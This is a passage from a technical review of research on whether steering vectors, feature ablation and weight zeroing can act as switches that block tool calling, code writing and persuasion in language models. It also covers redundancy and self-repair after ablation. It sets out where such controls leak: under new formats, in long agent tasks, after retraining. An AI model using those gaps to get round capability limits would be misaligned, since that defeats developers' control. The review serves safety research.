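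If this explanation is right, the vector works best where the tool matters least. That suits a developer who wants to spend less on tool calls, but one who wants to block a capability most needs to stop the calls that let the model do something it otherwise couldn't.

The vector also did some damage that the number of calls can't explain. Accuracy on current information fell by 10 to 14 points in all five models. Mistral-Nemo's fell from 59% to 47%, even though it made as many calls as before. Lost calls are the obvious explanation for the drop on a third set of tasks, which required the model to ask users for missing details. Llama-3.1-8B went from 3.77 calls to 1.32 on these tasks, and its score for recovering the details dropped from 55% to 16%.

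Even the best result in the table, 0.13 calls per question, is about one call for every eight questions, and the prompt already told the model to use the tool only when necessary.

The vector does more than stop the model from writing the word "Code" after hash marks, but its effect depends on the format. Chen and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B on maths. They built a vector from solutions with headings, which removed 92.9% of tool calls when the format stayed the same. When the model instead wrote its actions as JSON, a structured data format with no such headings, the same vector removed 63.9% of calls and barely affected accuracy. A vector built from JSON removed only 15.5% of calls written under headings. When they built and tested the vector in JSON, calls fell by 72.9%, but accuracy dropped from 33% to 1% because much of the output was malformed. The original vector's effect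 also varied when they renamed the heading, removing 91.5% of calls under "Compute" and 55.5% under "Execute". A developer who lets customers define their own formats would have to test the switch on many of them.

### Why removing a direction can increase tool use

Ablation in the strict sense, which projects the vector out, backfired by raising the average number of tool calls for every model in all three subjects. On current-information questions, it nearly doubled the number for Llama-3.1-8B.

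The same team saw this again with a different direction, and this time they could explain it. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) scored thousands of questions by how likely the model was to begin its reply with the marker that opens a tool call. They averaged the activations at the end of the prompt for the top tenth and the bottom tenth of questions, then subtracted the bottom average from the top one. The resulting direction, v, points towards calling a tool.

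Projection sets v·x, the amount of v in the activations, to zero. Zero sounds neutral, but in the two models they examined the usual value was negative. Setting it to zero therefore moved the model towards calling. If μ is the average of v·x over ordinary questions and s is its standard deviation, projection moves a typical question up by −μ/s standard deviations. This was 2.1 for Qwen3-4B and 1.3 for Gemma-4-E4B. The researchers also clamped v·x to other values and measured the share of 150 questions on which the model called a tool:

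| Value of v·x | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Two standard deviations below average | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Zero (projection) | 0.11 | 0.90 |

Mean ablation would also have been a mistake for Gemma. Holding v·x at its average raised the call rate from 37% to 61%, because this removed the variation between questions that had kept the model from calling on some of them. Projection had a stronger effect of the same kind, raising Gemma's search rate from 95% to 99% on questions about obscure subjects and from 69% to 97% on questions about well-known ones. So the direction carries information about when a call is worthwhile. To suppress calls, the researchers had to push v·x well below its normal value.

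This account doesn't fully explain the heading experiments, where activations before a tool call tended to point against the vector. Projection should therefore, if anything, have made calls less likely. Chen and colleagues say the mechanism remains unresolved. A developer should measure where activations normally lie along a direction before deciding how to disable it, and should test the result because the geometry may not predict the effect.

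### Turning the call rate down

Adding the second direction, v, made models call tools more often, and subtracting it made them call tools less often. To test call rates, Chen and colleagues added αv to the activations at every token, with a positive α to encourage calls and a negative α to discourage them. Without steering, five models called tools on between 7% and 83% of 600 questions. At α = −2, the rate was 0% for all five. At α = +2, it was 100% for four of them and 82% for Qwen3-4B.

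The direction also generalised to new tools. The researchers built it with a search engine, a calculator and a Python interpreter, then tested it on six others, including email, database queries and translation. At α = −2, the log-probability of opening a call dropped by 20 to 27, so the probability fell by a factor of at least several hundred million. For five of the six tools, this direction outperformed one built for that tool alone.

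This is the strongest evidence in favour of an internal switch for tool use, and it has some important limits:

- The figures of 0.00 come from a neutral prompt that allowed tools without requiring them. The researchers also had a prompt that urged the model to search, but they used it to study the trade-off between cost and accuracy, with no setting below α = −1.
- The huge drop in log-probability applies to the first token of the reply. Some calls begin later, after the model has written some text.
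- More steering isn't always better. At one late layer of Qwen3-4B, α = −2 lowered the log-probability by 11.6, while α = −4 lowered it by only 3.9.
- For models that reason at length before answering, the researchers had to bypass the reasoning to make the decision readable. Ke and colleagues similarly found that when a model reasons first, the clearest signal moves from the end of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

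Gong and colleagues provide the best test of whether such results carry over to a working agent. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept those where the verb determined whether Qwen3-8B called a tool. They computed the average difference in activations across 300 pairs, at the last token of the prompt in layer 24. Subtracting this vector at that token and layer stopped every call on the held-out pairs. It also stopped every call in tests with web search, database queries and email, when the vector's length was adjusted for each new domain.

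These were easy cases, because the researchers had chosen pairs in which a single word was enough to flip the decision. On requests that implied a need for a tool without asking for one, subtracting the vector stopped 93.1% of calls, and at 1.5 times the strength it stopped all 160. They then applied the original vector in the middle of multi-turn tasks from the telecoms part of τ²-Bench, a benchmark for agents. These prompts ran from about 5,000 to 16,000 tokens and offered 16 to 43 tools. The call rate fell only from 99.5% to 63.0%. A random vector of the same length stopped 1.5% of calls, so the effect is real. This test used the vector at its original strength, and a higher strength might have stopped more calls.

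Gong and colleagues also examined what the vector represents. They found that the prompt creates a strong tendency to call a tool and that verbs like "discuss" activate features indicating that no tool is needed. They had expected instead that verbs like "write" would generate a signal to call. The "no tool" features counteract the tendency over three layers, and the vector is roughly the reverse of their combined effect. Subtracting it therefore seems to make the model treat a request as one that doesn't require a tool. That would make the model less likely to call a tool without removing its ability to do so. It might also explain why the intervention was weaker in long tasks, where the need for a tool is often obvious from the history.

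### Correcting unnecessary calls

Several projects aim to suppress only the tool calls that a model shouldn't make. Their results also show how much tool calling remains when researchers reduce the features associated with it.

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, trained SAEs on six models and found two groups of features. One was more active when the model called a tool, the other when it asked the user for missing information. For each prompt they computed a margin m, the average activation of the first group minus that of the second, and fitted the curve

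P(call) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βm + β₀))

β₀ was positive in all six models, so each was more likely than not to call a tool when activity in the two groups was equal. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probability of a call at equal activity was 0.894. If these features alone determined the decision, β₀ would be zero and that probability would be 0.5.

If a developer ablated both groups of features by setting them to zero, m would be zero, and the fitted curve would predict a call on 89% of prompts. Zeroing only the features for calling would reduce calls when the opposing features were active, but would leave a strong tendency to call when they were inactive. This is an extrapolation from a fitted curve, and disabling so many features could have other effects, but it gives a reason to expect that the identified features don't account for the whole tendency to call.

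A milder intervention supports the same conclusion. After the activation of the top features for calling was halved, the models still made 85% to 95% of the calls they should have made, a loss of 2 to 7 points. A single added sentence telling the model to ask before acting if the request lacked details had a much larger effect, cutting the share of correct calls in Ministral-3-8B from 92% to 36%.

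Shi and colleagues' main method shifts the activations by an amount calculated to cancel β₀. In five of the six models, this raised by 4 to 17 points the share of cases in which the model correctly refrained from calling a tool. The sixth, Gemma-3-4B, didn't improve. They describe the method as a knob for how readily a model calls tools, and say it doesn't alter the underlying capability.

Other methods steer only when a detector predicts a mistake. Across six models, Ke and colleagues reduced the rate of tool calls when no suitable tool was available from 13.1% to 2.6%, and raised accuracy on tasks that did need a tool from 68.9% to 83.1%. *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cut false calls by Qwen2.5-1.5B from 15% to 5% and also made the model better at calling tools when it should. These are good results for an assistant, but they are weak evidence that such methods can block tool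 use, because a method that improves legitimate tool use has left the skill in place.

### Blocking one tool among many

A developer who wants an agent to search the web but never send email needs control over which tool it chooses. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over two or three example requests for each tool. Subtracting tool a's average from tool b's gave a direction that pushes the model from a to b. To isolate the choice of tool, they wrote the start of the call themselves, so that the model's next words had to be a tool's name.

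Across eight models, adding this direction switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of 210 ordered pairs. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1% of pairs. At middle layers, steering still worked after the researchers removed the part of the direction that directly raises the score of the tool's name, so at least part of the direction's effect is on the selection itself.

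Steering was imprecise, however. It never switched between close synonyms such as send_email and send_message, because their averages were nearly parallel. On a list of real tools, three from each of five fields, steering usually reached the right field but chose the right tool in only 23% to 37% of pairs. It failed every time between tools in the same field. Some of this imprecision arose because the method changed only the first token of the name in these tests, so it couldn't separate names that begin alike. Some of the readable signal may also reflect the topic of the request, since on one benchmark a small text encoder given only the request identified the right tool about as well as the models' activations did.

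Redirecting calls to a chosen tool, as Wu and colleagues did, is different from blocking one. Pushing a model away from send_email would presumably either push it away from send_message too or fail to stop calls to either. The direction that sets the overall call rate doesn't help, because it leaves the choice of tool mostly unchanged. When Chen and colleagues used it to raise Qwen3-4B's call rate from 7% to 82%, 99% of the calls on maths questions still went to the calculator. It is far easier to forbid a single tool by leaving it out of the prompt and having the software refuse calls to it.

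### Disrupting the format of the call

The last possible target is the tool-call format. A model that couldn't produce it would be unable to use tools in the ordinary way.

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, compared the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version that had learned to make structured tool calls through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They used a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but learns one dictionary of features for two models at once. It takes both models' activations on the same text and produces a single list of feature activations f_1 to f_F. Each feature has two directions, one for each model:

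x_A ≈ f_1·d_1^A + … + f_F·d_F^A

x_B ≈ f_1·d_1^B + … + f_F·d_F^B

Constant terms are left out here. If a feature has a direction in the trained model, A, but none in model B, it may represent something that the extra training added. The preferred version forces this separation by reserving some features for A and some for B, and sharing the rest. The steering experiment amplified a set of features in A by adding (α − 1)·f_i·d_i^A for each.

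Amplifying one of A's reserved features by a factor of 32 raised the share of prompts on which the model named a valid tool by 65.0 points. The feature was active on the markers and boilerplate that surround a tool call. With only 40 prompts, the 95% confidence interval ran from 48 to 82 points. This is a large effect for one feature, but amplifying 38 shared features produced a similar gain of 62.5 points, and amplifying 33 features from an ordinary crosscoder, which has no reserved features, produced a gain of 70.0.

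For a switch, the existence of several routes matters more than the size of the effect. Setting α = 0 in the same formula would zero-ablate a feature. Shportko and colleagues suggest doing this to suppress unwanted behaviour, but they didn't test it. Amplification shows that a feature can be enough to produce more calls, but not that the model needs it, and the results for the shared features are a reason to doubt that it does. Shportko and colleagues also say that they measured the propensity to write correct calls under a fixed prompt and didn't try to get the best tool use out of the base model.

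One of their side results shows that a model can choose a correct tool without formatting the call correctly. When they replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, it began to name a correct tool on an average of 6.8% of prompts, up from none. But it named the tools in ordinary prose and never produced the required structure with any of the 48 crosscoders they trained. A switch that broke only the format could leave a model in a similar state, and customers could still extract commands from its prose.

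### From fewer calls to none

A reduction in calls can be impressive and still be useless as a block, because an agent makes many decisions. If each decision has a probability p of producing a forbidden call, and the decisions are independent, the probability of at least one call in n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In the telecoms tasks of Gong and colleagues, p was 0.63 after the intervention, so three decisions would give a 95% chance of at least one call. On implied requests, p was much lower, at 0.069, but 20 decisions would still give a 76% chance. Even if a model made no calls in 600 questions, the number Chen and colleagues used to test each model, the result would be consistent with a true rate of one in 200. At that rate, an agent would have a 39% chance of making at least one call over 100 decisions. Real decisions aren't independent, since an agent that fails to get what it needs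 may try again or give up, but the formula shows roughly how low the rate has to be.

More questions of the same kind would narrow the statistical uncertainty but wouldn't show what happens when a call is necessary and the prompt demands one. A test for a complete block should therefore use tasks that the model can't finish without a tool, explicit instructions to call it, unfamiliar formats and long histories of earlier calls. It should count both calls that begin partway through a reply and usable commands written in prose. In the existing results, suppression weakens as conditions move in this direction, falling from 100% on matched prompts to 37% in long tasks.

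So far, internal steering is a good way to set how readily a model calls tools. A developer who must prevent every call from executing still needs the software block, and could add steering to stop the agent from wasting time on requests the software will refuse.

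## Code generation and persuasion

A developer can block a tool call in the surrounding software, but this doesn't stop the model from writing a program or an argument as text. Researchers have reduced a model's coding score to zero by deleting a small set of weights, though this also weakened its other abilities somewhat. There appears to be no published switch for persuasion, which may not depend on a separate part of the model that could be switched off.

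### Deleting the weights that matter for code

Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, looked for the ability to write code in the model's weights instead of its activations. They first estimated how much each weight matters for predicting code. If θ_i is a weight and g_i(x) is the gradient of the prediction loss on text x with respect to that weight, then

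importance_i = Σ_d |θ_i · Σ_(x in d) g_i(x)|

where each d is the set of texts in one programming language. A weight multiplied by its gradient approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero, so a high score marks a weight the model would miss.

They then computed the same score on Wikipedia articles in six human languages. They selected the top fraction k of weights for code, excluded any that were also in the top k for the Wikipedia articles, and set the remaining selected weights to zero. At k = 0.5%, this "region" contained about 24 million weights in Llama-3.1-8B, or roughly 0.3% of the model.

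The researchers tested code generation with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python functions. A function passes only if it runs and gives the right results. They tested maths with GSM8K, a set of school problems that O'Brien and colleagues also used. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of weights outside the region, matched for size and position in the network. The table gives scores in percent at k = 0.5%.

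| Model | Code: unchanged | Code: region zeroed | Code: control | Maths: unchanged | Maths: region zeroed | Maths: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 | 0.0 | 59.8 | 81.5 | 18.0 | 74.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.4 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 54.0 | 32.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.8 | 0.0 | 47.0 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 63.5 |

Removing the weights reduced all three models' HumanEval scores to zero, while the controls lost little, so the effect depends on which weights are removed, not just how many. HumanEval tests Python, but the code used to find the region covered ten other programming languages. Few of the feature-based methods generalize this well to a language not used in the selection.

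### How much else goes with it

Whether this counts as selective depends on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the region lowered the maths score by 63.5 points, while zeroing the control weights lowered it by only 7, so the region matters almost as much for maths as for code. In the other two models, zeroing the region lowered maths scores by only 7 or 8 points more than zeroing the control weights did. Three models are too few to show why they differ.

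Llama-3.1-8B also got worse at ordinary text. Its score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday description, fell from 78.6% to 68.4%. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 8.3 to 15.3, compared with 9.4 for the control. The model still works as a language model, but a school that bought it without code would get a much worse maths tutor. Kum and colleagues call the region "code-biased rather than code-exclusive", which is a fair description for the two smaller models but understates how much the region affects other abilities in Llama-3.1-8B.

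Some of the damage probably comes from the selection rule. Wikipedia contains little step-by-step calculation, so weights used for both code and maths can rank high for code without ranking high for general text. Researchers who compared hazardous biology with Wikipedia had the same problem. Adding worked maths problems to the comparison text is an obvious remedy, but the paper doesn't report a test of it.

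Removing the last few coding successes also sharply reduced maths performance. At k = 0.25%, Llama-3.1-8B still solved six HumanEval problems (3.7%) and scored 47.5% on maths. Doubling k eliminated those six successes but lowered the maths score by another 29.5 points. If a developer needs to block every success, most of the collateral damage may come from removing the final few percent.

### Whether the region survives changes to the model

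Companies rarely deploy a model with the exact weights that researchers studied. They quantise it, storing each weight less precisely, or prune it, setting the least useful weights to zero. They also adapt it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small correction to the weights. Kum and colleagues tested whether a region found before such a change still works afterwards.

The tests covered seven changes to each of the three models: three ways of quantising to 4 bits, three ways of pruning 30% of the weights, and LoRA training. Zeroing the old region reduced coding scores to zero or close to it in all 21 cases. The effect was weakest in Mistral-7B with LoRA, which kept just under a tenth of its score. The matched controls kept between 61% and 115% of their scores.

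The researchers also repeated the search on each changed model. This table gives the percentage of the old region that the new search selected again, at the setting they used for each case.

| Change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised by simple rounding | 53.0 | 57.5 | 45.5 |
| Quantised with AWQ | 71.2 | 71.8 | 56.5 |
| Quantised with GPTQ | 62.4 | 65.5 | 40.6 |
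| Pruned by weight size | 22.4 | 66.6 | 42.5 |
| Pruned with Wanda | 69.3 | 72.0 | 42.7 |
| Pruned with SparseGPT | 62.3 | 70.2 | 44.3 |
| Trained with LoRA | 73.0 | 40.6 | 65.8 |

Repeating the search on an unchanged model with different text samples recovered at least 92.7% of the region, so sampling variation can't explain these figures. The old region still worked even where only a fifth of it reappeared. A developer could therefore find the region once and reuse it for several compressed versions of the model, since a low overlap doesn't necessarily mean the old region has stopped working.

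The new region generally worked too. Zeroing it brought coding performance to zero in 15 of the 21 cases and to at most 3 points in five others. Mistral-7B with LoRA was again the exception, at 9.1 points.

Kum and colleagues then separately zeroed the weights selected by both searches, by only the first, and by only the second. Zeroing the shared weights lowered the coding score most in 20 of 21 cases, but brought it to zero in only four. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B pruned by weight size, where the two searches overlapped least. Its coding score fell from 53.0% to 22.6% without the shared weights, to 13.4% without those selected only by the first search, and to 6.1% without those selected only by the second.

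These figures also suggest that intersecting two searches could make a switch more selective with little extra work, though nobody has yet tested it for that purpose. In Llama-3.1-8B pruned with SparseGPT, zeroing the whole new region took coding from 57.9% to zero and maths from 79.0% to 18.0%. Zeroing only the shared weights also took coding to zero but left maths at 58.0%. The smaller number of weights doesn't fully explain the difference, because a stricter threshold of k = 0.25% left maths at 34.0%. Pruning with Wanda gave a similar result, and so did all three ways of quantising, except that coding stayed just above zero, at 0.6% to 1.2%. In these five versions of the model, much of the harm to maths came from zeroing weights that could have been kept while restoring almost none of the ability to code. The other two versions didn't follow this pattern. The one pruned by weight size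 kept much of its coding, and the one trained with LoRA still scored 7.3% on code, with maths at 44.0% compared with 37.5% when the whole new region was zeroed.

### What a score of zero leaves open

A model gets no credit on HumanEval for a solution that uses the right algorithm but has one syntax error. A model that scores zero may therefore no longer understand programming, or it may still be able to describe the right algorithm in English but not write valid Python. In the second case, it would still be useful to someone who could turn the description into working code by hand or with another program.

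The researchers also made only one attempt per problem, taking the most likely token at every step. They didn't try worked examples, repeated sampling or requests for pseudocode, so the results are little evidence of how the model would perform under strong elicitation. They chose the value of k at which the HumanEval score reached zero and didn't confirm that choice on a separate set of problems.

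The LoRA result does not show that the switch resists retraining. The researchers trained the model on 500 general instructions and then zeroed the region. They never zeroed the region first and then trained the model to code again, which is what an attacker with weight access would do.

Writing code and executing it need different switches. A sandbox that blocks execution doesn't stop a model from writing programs, which is the ability HumanEval measures. But an agent that can't write a new program might still run an existing one through a tool. When Chen and colleagues steered models away from code, they counted calls to an interpreter, so their results don't show whether the models could still write the programs.

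### Which abilities separate cleanly

If code is entangled with maths, other abilities may be easier or harder to isolate. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, compared 24 of them with one method. They trained a small LoRA correction to make the model unable to tell right answers from wrong ones on the target task. Its main loss is

log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer)

and training tries to shrink this gap to zero. Other terms keep the correction small and penalise it for having any effect on general text. The method therefore searches for a removal that does little harm, whereas Kum and colleagues measured the harm only after choosing the weights.

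A trained correction suppressed a model's ability to track which person in a sentence gave something to whom more than eight standard methods did, with much less damage to general performance. The standard methods first located the model parts that seemed important for the task and then added noise to them. All eight raised perplexity from 11.1 to between 19.7 and 210 and cut a general score from 0.50 to 0.25 or less. With the trained correction, perplexity was 11.2 and the general score was 0.49.

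The wider comparison, in the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, gave very uneven results. Before any removal, the model had a perplexity of 11.1 and answered 49.7% of questions correctly across the 24 tasks.

| Ability removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity after | All 24 tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100.0% | 0.0% | 11.1 | 51.6% |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% | 19.4% | 11.2 | 48.0% |
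| Translation | 82.5% | 57.5% | 11.1 | 51.3% |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1% | 24.1% | 17.2 | 42.6% |
| Dialogue | 82.5% | 0.0% | 13.6 | 41.3% |
| Language generation | 100.0% | 77.8% | 50.6 | 41.5% |

Removing arithmetic or moral reasoning did little visible damage to the rest of the model, but removing dialogue, reading comprehension or language generation did more. Removing dialogue lowered the score across 24 tasks by 8 points, when the loss of dialogue alone could have lowered it by at most about 4. Removing language generation more than quadrupled perplexity but left most of the target accuracy in place. Fu and colleagues attribute this to broad, shared circuitry, which is a reasonable reading. Trying to remove spatial reasoning slightly raised accuracy on it.

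The clean cases are less impressive than they look. The moral questions include "Is it right to help others?", where "yes" is right and "no" is wrong. A correction could spoil such answers just by disturbing the choice between two short words. Each task also had only 20 to 40 test questions. In some name-tracking examples the model came to prefer the wrong name, which suggests that it still had information about which name was right. The training changes what the model outputs, so it may be masking an ability instead of removing it.

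The 24 tasks didn't include code or persuasion. But persuading someone in conversation requires dialogue, reading comprehension and fluent writing, which were the hardest abilities to separate.

### Looking for persuasion inside the model

*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between attempting to persuade and succeeding. A model attempts persuasion when it argues for one side or uses rhetoric to influence someone, and it succeeds if that person's belief changes. How often a model attempts persuasion under ordinary prompts is a propensity, while how often it succeeds when asked to persuade is closer to a capability.

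Researchers can detect traces of persuasion in a model's activations. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) trained linear probes on a small Llama model as it read conversations between other speakers. One probe predicted whether the listener had been persuaded, one identified the type of appeal (logical, emotional or based on credibility), and others estimated the listener's personality. On synthetic conversations, the first probe was perfect by the second-to-last turn. On real conversations about giving to charity, it worked best around the middle, where people usually said whether they would donate.

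The timing suggests that the probe largely detects the listener's response. Its output dropped sharply when one listener refused to give and rose again when the two exchanged friendly goodbyes. The probe may be useful for monitoring long conversations, but it doesn't locate what makes a speaker convincing. Jaipersaud and colleagues didn't alter any activations, so their results don't show whether the model uses these signals when it writes.

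Chang and colleagues did intervene, but to increase persuasion rather than reduce it. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct conversations with simulated users who doubted a claim, and removed the usual instruction to persuade. Another model judged whether each reply tried to persuade the user. They built one steering vector from 36 pairs of replies that did and didn't attempt persuasion, and three more from unrelated traits: being evil, flattering users and making things up. They steered at single layers and at all layers.

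None of the vectors consistently changed how often the model attempted persuasion. The largest reported increase from single-layer steering was 4 percentage points, from 24% to 28% on conspiracy theories, and rates in most other categories fell slightly. The vector built from persuasion itself did no better than the others. Fine-tuning the model's weights on about 1,000 truthful arguments about harmless topics, however, raised attempts to persuade people of conspiracy theories from 23% to 59%.

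This result is discouraging for a steering-based switch, but it covers only one model and a few vectors at limited strengths. A better vector may exist, and subtracting a vector could have effects that don't appear when it is added. Even a successful result would have shown only that steering changes the model's attempts to persuade, not how persuasive it could be on request.

Some research examines how models are persuaded rather than how they persuade others. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), Sun, Kong and colleagues traced how misleading text makes a model switch to a wrong multiple-choice answer. A few attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention mechanism) copy whichever option they attend to, and misleading text redirects them to the wrong one. Changing those heads could make a model harder to fool, but it probably wouldn't make the model's own arguments less convincing.

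### What makes a model persuasive

Experiments on people give a better idea of what a persuasion switch would have to remove. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned nearly 77,000 British adults to conversations with 19 language models on 707 political issues. It then compared their opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

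Researchers gave the models one of eight prompts. The most effective prompt, an instruction to offer facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Prompts based on moral reframing and deep canvassing, two established campaign techniques, did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model information about the person it was trying to persuade added less than half a point on average.

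The number of fact-checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and 75% among models that AI companies had trained for release. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The claims didn't have to be true, and more persuasive settings tended to be less accurate, but telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive. Removing a model's tendency to lie would therefore leave much of its influence intact.

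A later experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing the cause. It compared AI systems with people, including 56 elite debaters who had time to prepare and earned bonuses for success. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters. After coaching against the AI, the debaters remained 4.1 points behind. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 50 words at human typing speed, which cut the average number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

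The limited AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who shifted opinions by 9.7 points. Cutting its claims from 37 to 12 per conversation removed only about 30% of its effect. Across conditions, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, and this drop works out at about 2.6 points for each halving. If that relationship held, the effect would reach zero at about one claim per conversation. This extrapolates crudely from two conditions, and slower replies may also have contributed to the drop. But it suggests that a model would have to give people almost no information before it stopped influencing them.

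### Whether persuasion has a part of its own

These results support an argument against a persuasion switch. Models persuade mainly by supplying relevant claims, which is also how they explain things. A switch that removed the ability to persuade would therefore also remove the ability to explain, leaving a model that couldn't teach history or compare two insurance policies.

The skill of working out what another person knows and wants could plausibly be a separate part of a model, but ablating it might leave persuasion largely unaffected. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 could get a target to choose one of three policies by revealing some facts and withholding others. When the target was a program that responded only to facts relevant to its goals, o3 did very well if it could see those goals,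 but no better than chance if it had to find them out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well in both cases. Against human targets, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, with a clear advantage when it could see what the targets knew and wanted. It therefore persuaded people without showing that it could discover and use their hidden goals.

The stronger objection is that an AI's effect on opinions may not predict its effect on actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI conversations to get people to sign real petitions. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, they found no sign that the ones that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. In a second study, the prompt telling the AI to give information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of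 eight at producing signatures. It still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best prompt, which combined all the techniques.

Persuasion therefore involves more than explaining. The other techniques included helping people plan when and how to act, and asking for a small commitment before a larger one. Tutors, coaches and project managers ordinarily use these skills too. Because all eight approaches worked, a switch that disabled one of them would leave seven others. The experiments show that several general skills are each enough to persuade people, and a developer would want to keep most of those skills. None of the experiments examined a model's internals, so they don't show that persuasion and explanation share internal mechanisms.

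The tendency to take sides is a more promising target. Chang and colleagues found that the untrained model usually gave balanced answers, while the fine-tuned version often argued for one position. A developer could try to suppress one-sided advocacy without suppressing explanation. That would limit the model's propensity to advocate, but a user could still ask for a summary of the evidence on one side and pass it to someone else, who would then be reading the kind of message that changed opinions in the experiments.

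### Why success is hard to measure without people

A tester can check code by running it thousands of times at little cost. Persuasion happens in someone else's mind, and a change of opinion after a conversation might have happened anyway. Researchers therefore need a comparison group:

effect = average opinion after a persuasive conversation − average opinion after a neutral one

Measuring persuasion takes many people because opinions vary so much. In the experiment with elite debaters, 1,030 conversations gave an estimated effect of 8.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.8 to 9.7. A test of the same size could miss an effect of a point or more that remained after a switch was applied. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many conversations, and every new prompt an attacker might try would need its own trial.

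The choice of outcome matters too. A switch that stopped a model from changing opinions might not stop it from collecting signatures, since the two effects were unrelated in the petition study. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations with debaters and AI, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The format also affects the result. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found every model more persuasive on immigration than a short video of a human advocate, but only the models could respond to participants. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, so testing a switch on single messages could understate the persuasive ability that remains.

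Simulated listeners are the obvious way to save money. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used one language model to persuade another and counted changes in the second model's stated position. They had 45 people review 149 of these conversations and found that the simulated listener generally changed its position in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. This shows that the simulation is plausible, but the reviewers weren't being persuaded themselves. Cheng and You also cite earlier work in which a model's ratings of persuasiveness correlated poorly with human judgements.

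In the o3 experiments, a tester who used only the program with hidden goals would have concluded that o3 couldn't persuade, although it persuaded real people better than human persuaders did. If a switch made a model fail with simulated listeners in a similar way, a developer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the switch had removed the model's ability to persuade. Simulations are still a cheap way to look for prompts that get around the switch, which can then be tried on people.

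No published study appears to show that disabling a model's internal features or weights stops it from persuading people when asked to. Chang and colleagues ran the closest experiment, but they steered the model toward persuasion, measured only its attempts to persuade, and found no consistent effect. Limiting the length and speed of a model's replies currently has better evidence than any internal method, but it still leaves the model about as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

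## Redundancy and self-repair after an ablation

Removing a component that produces a behaviour may not eliminate the behaviour, for two reasons. Other components may already have been doing the same job (redundancy), or later components may change their output once the component is gone and make up part of the loss (self-repair).

Suppose a model calls a tool whenever its score for doing so exceeds 2, and components A and B each add 3 to the score. If a developer removes A, the score drops from 6 to 3 and the model still makes the call, with no change in B. Now suppose B adds nothing while A is present but adds 3 when A is missing. Removing A leaves the score at 3, and the model again makes the call. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to compare B's output before and after the ablation.

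A search of the intact model can find a redundant component because it is already active, but a backup that becomes active only after another component fails may look just like a component with no role. In the tool-calling experiments, amplifying any of several groups of features produced calls, which suggests redundancy. Evidence on self-repair comes almost entirely from simpler behaviours, such as recalling a fact or choosing the right name, so its importance for agentic capabilities has to be inferred.

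### The Hydra effect

Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found "backup heads" for one grammatical task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of behaviour in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, and named it after the monster that grows new heads. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played.

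They measured each layer's importance in two ways. Its direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit, or raw score, of the token the model rates most likely. Its total effect is the change in that logit when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should have been at least as large, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break whatever depends on it.

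Two responses explained the gap. After the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more than before, and some late MLPs that normally push the leading token's logit down did so less. Together, the responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle of the network, where they were strongest. DeepMind trained the model without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't have caused these responses.

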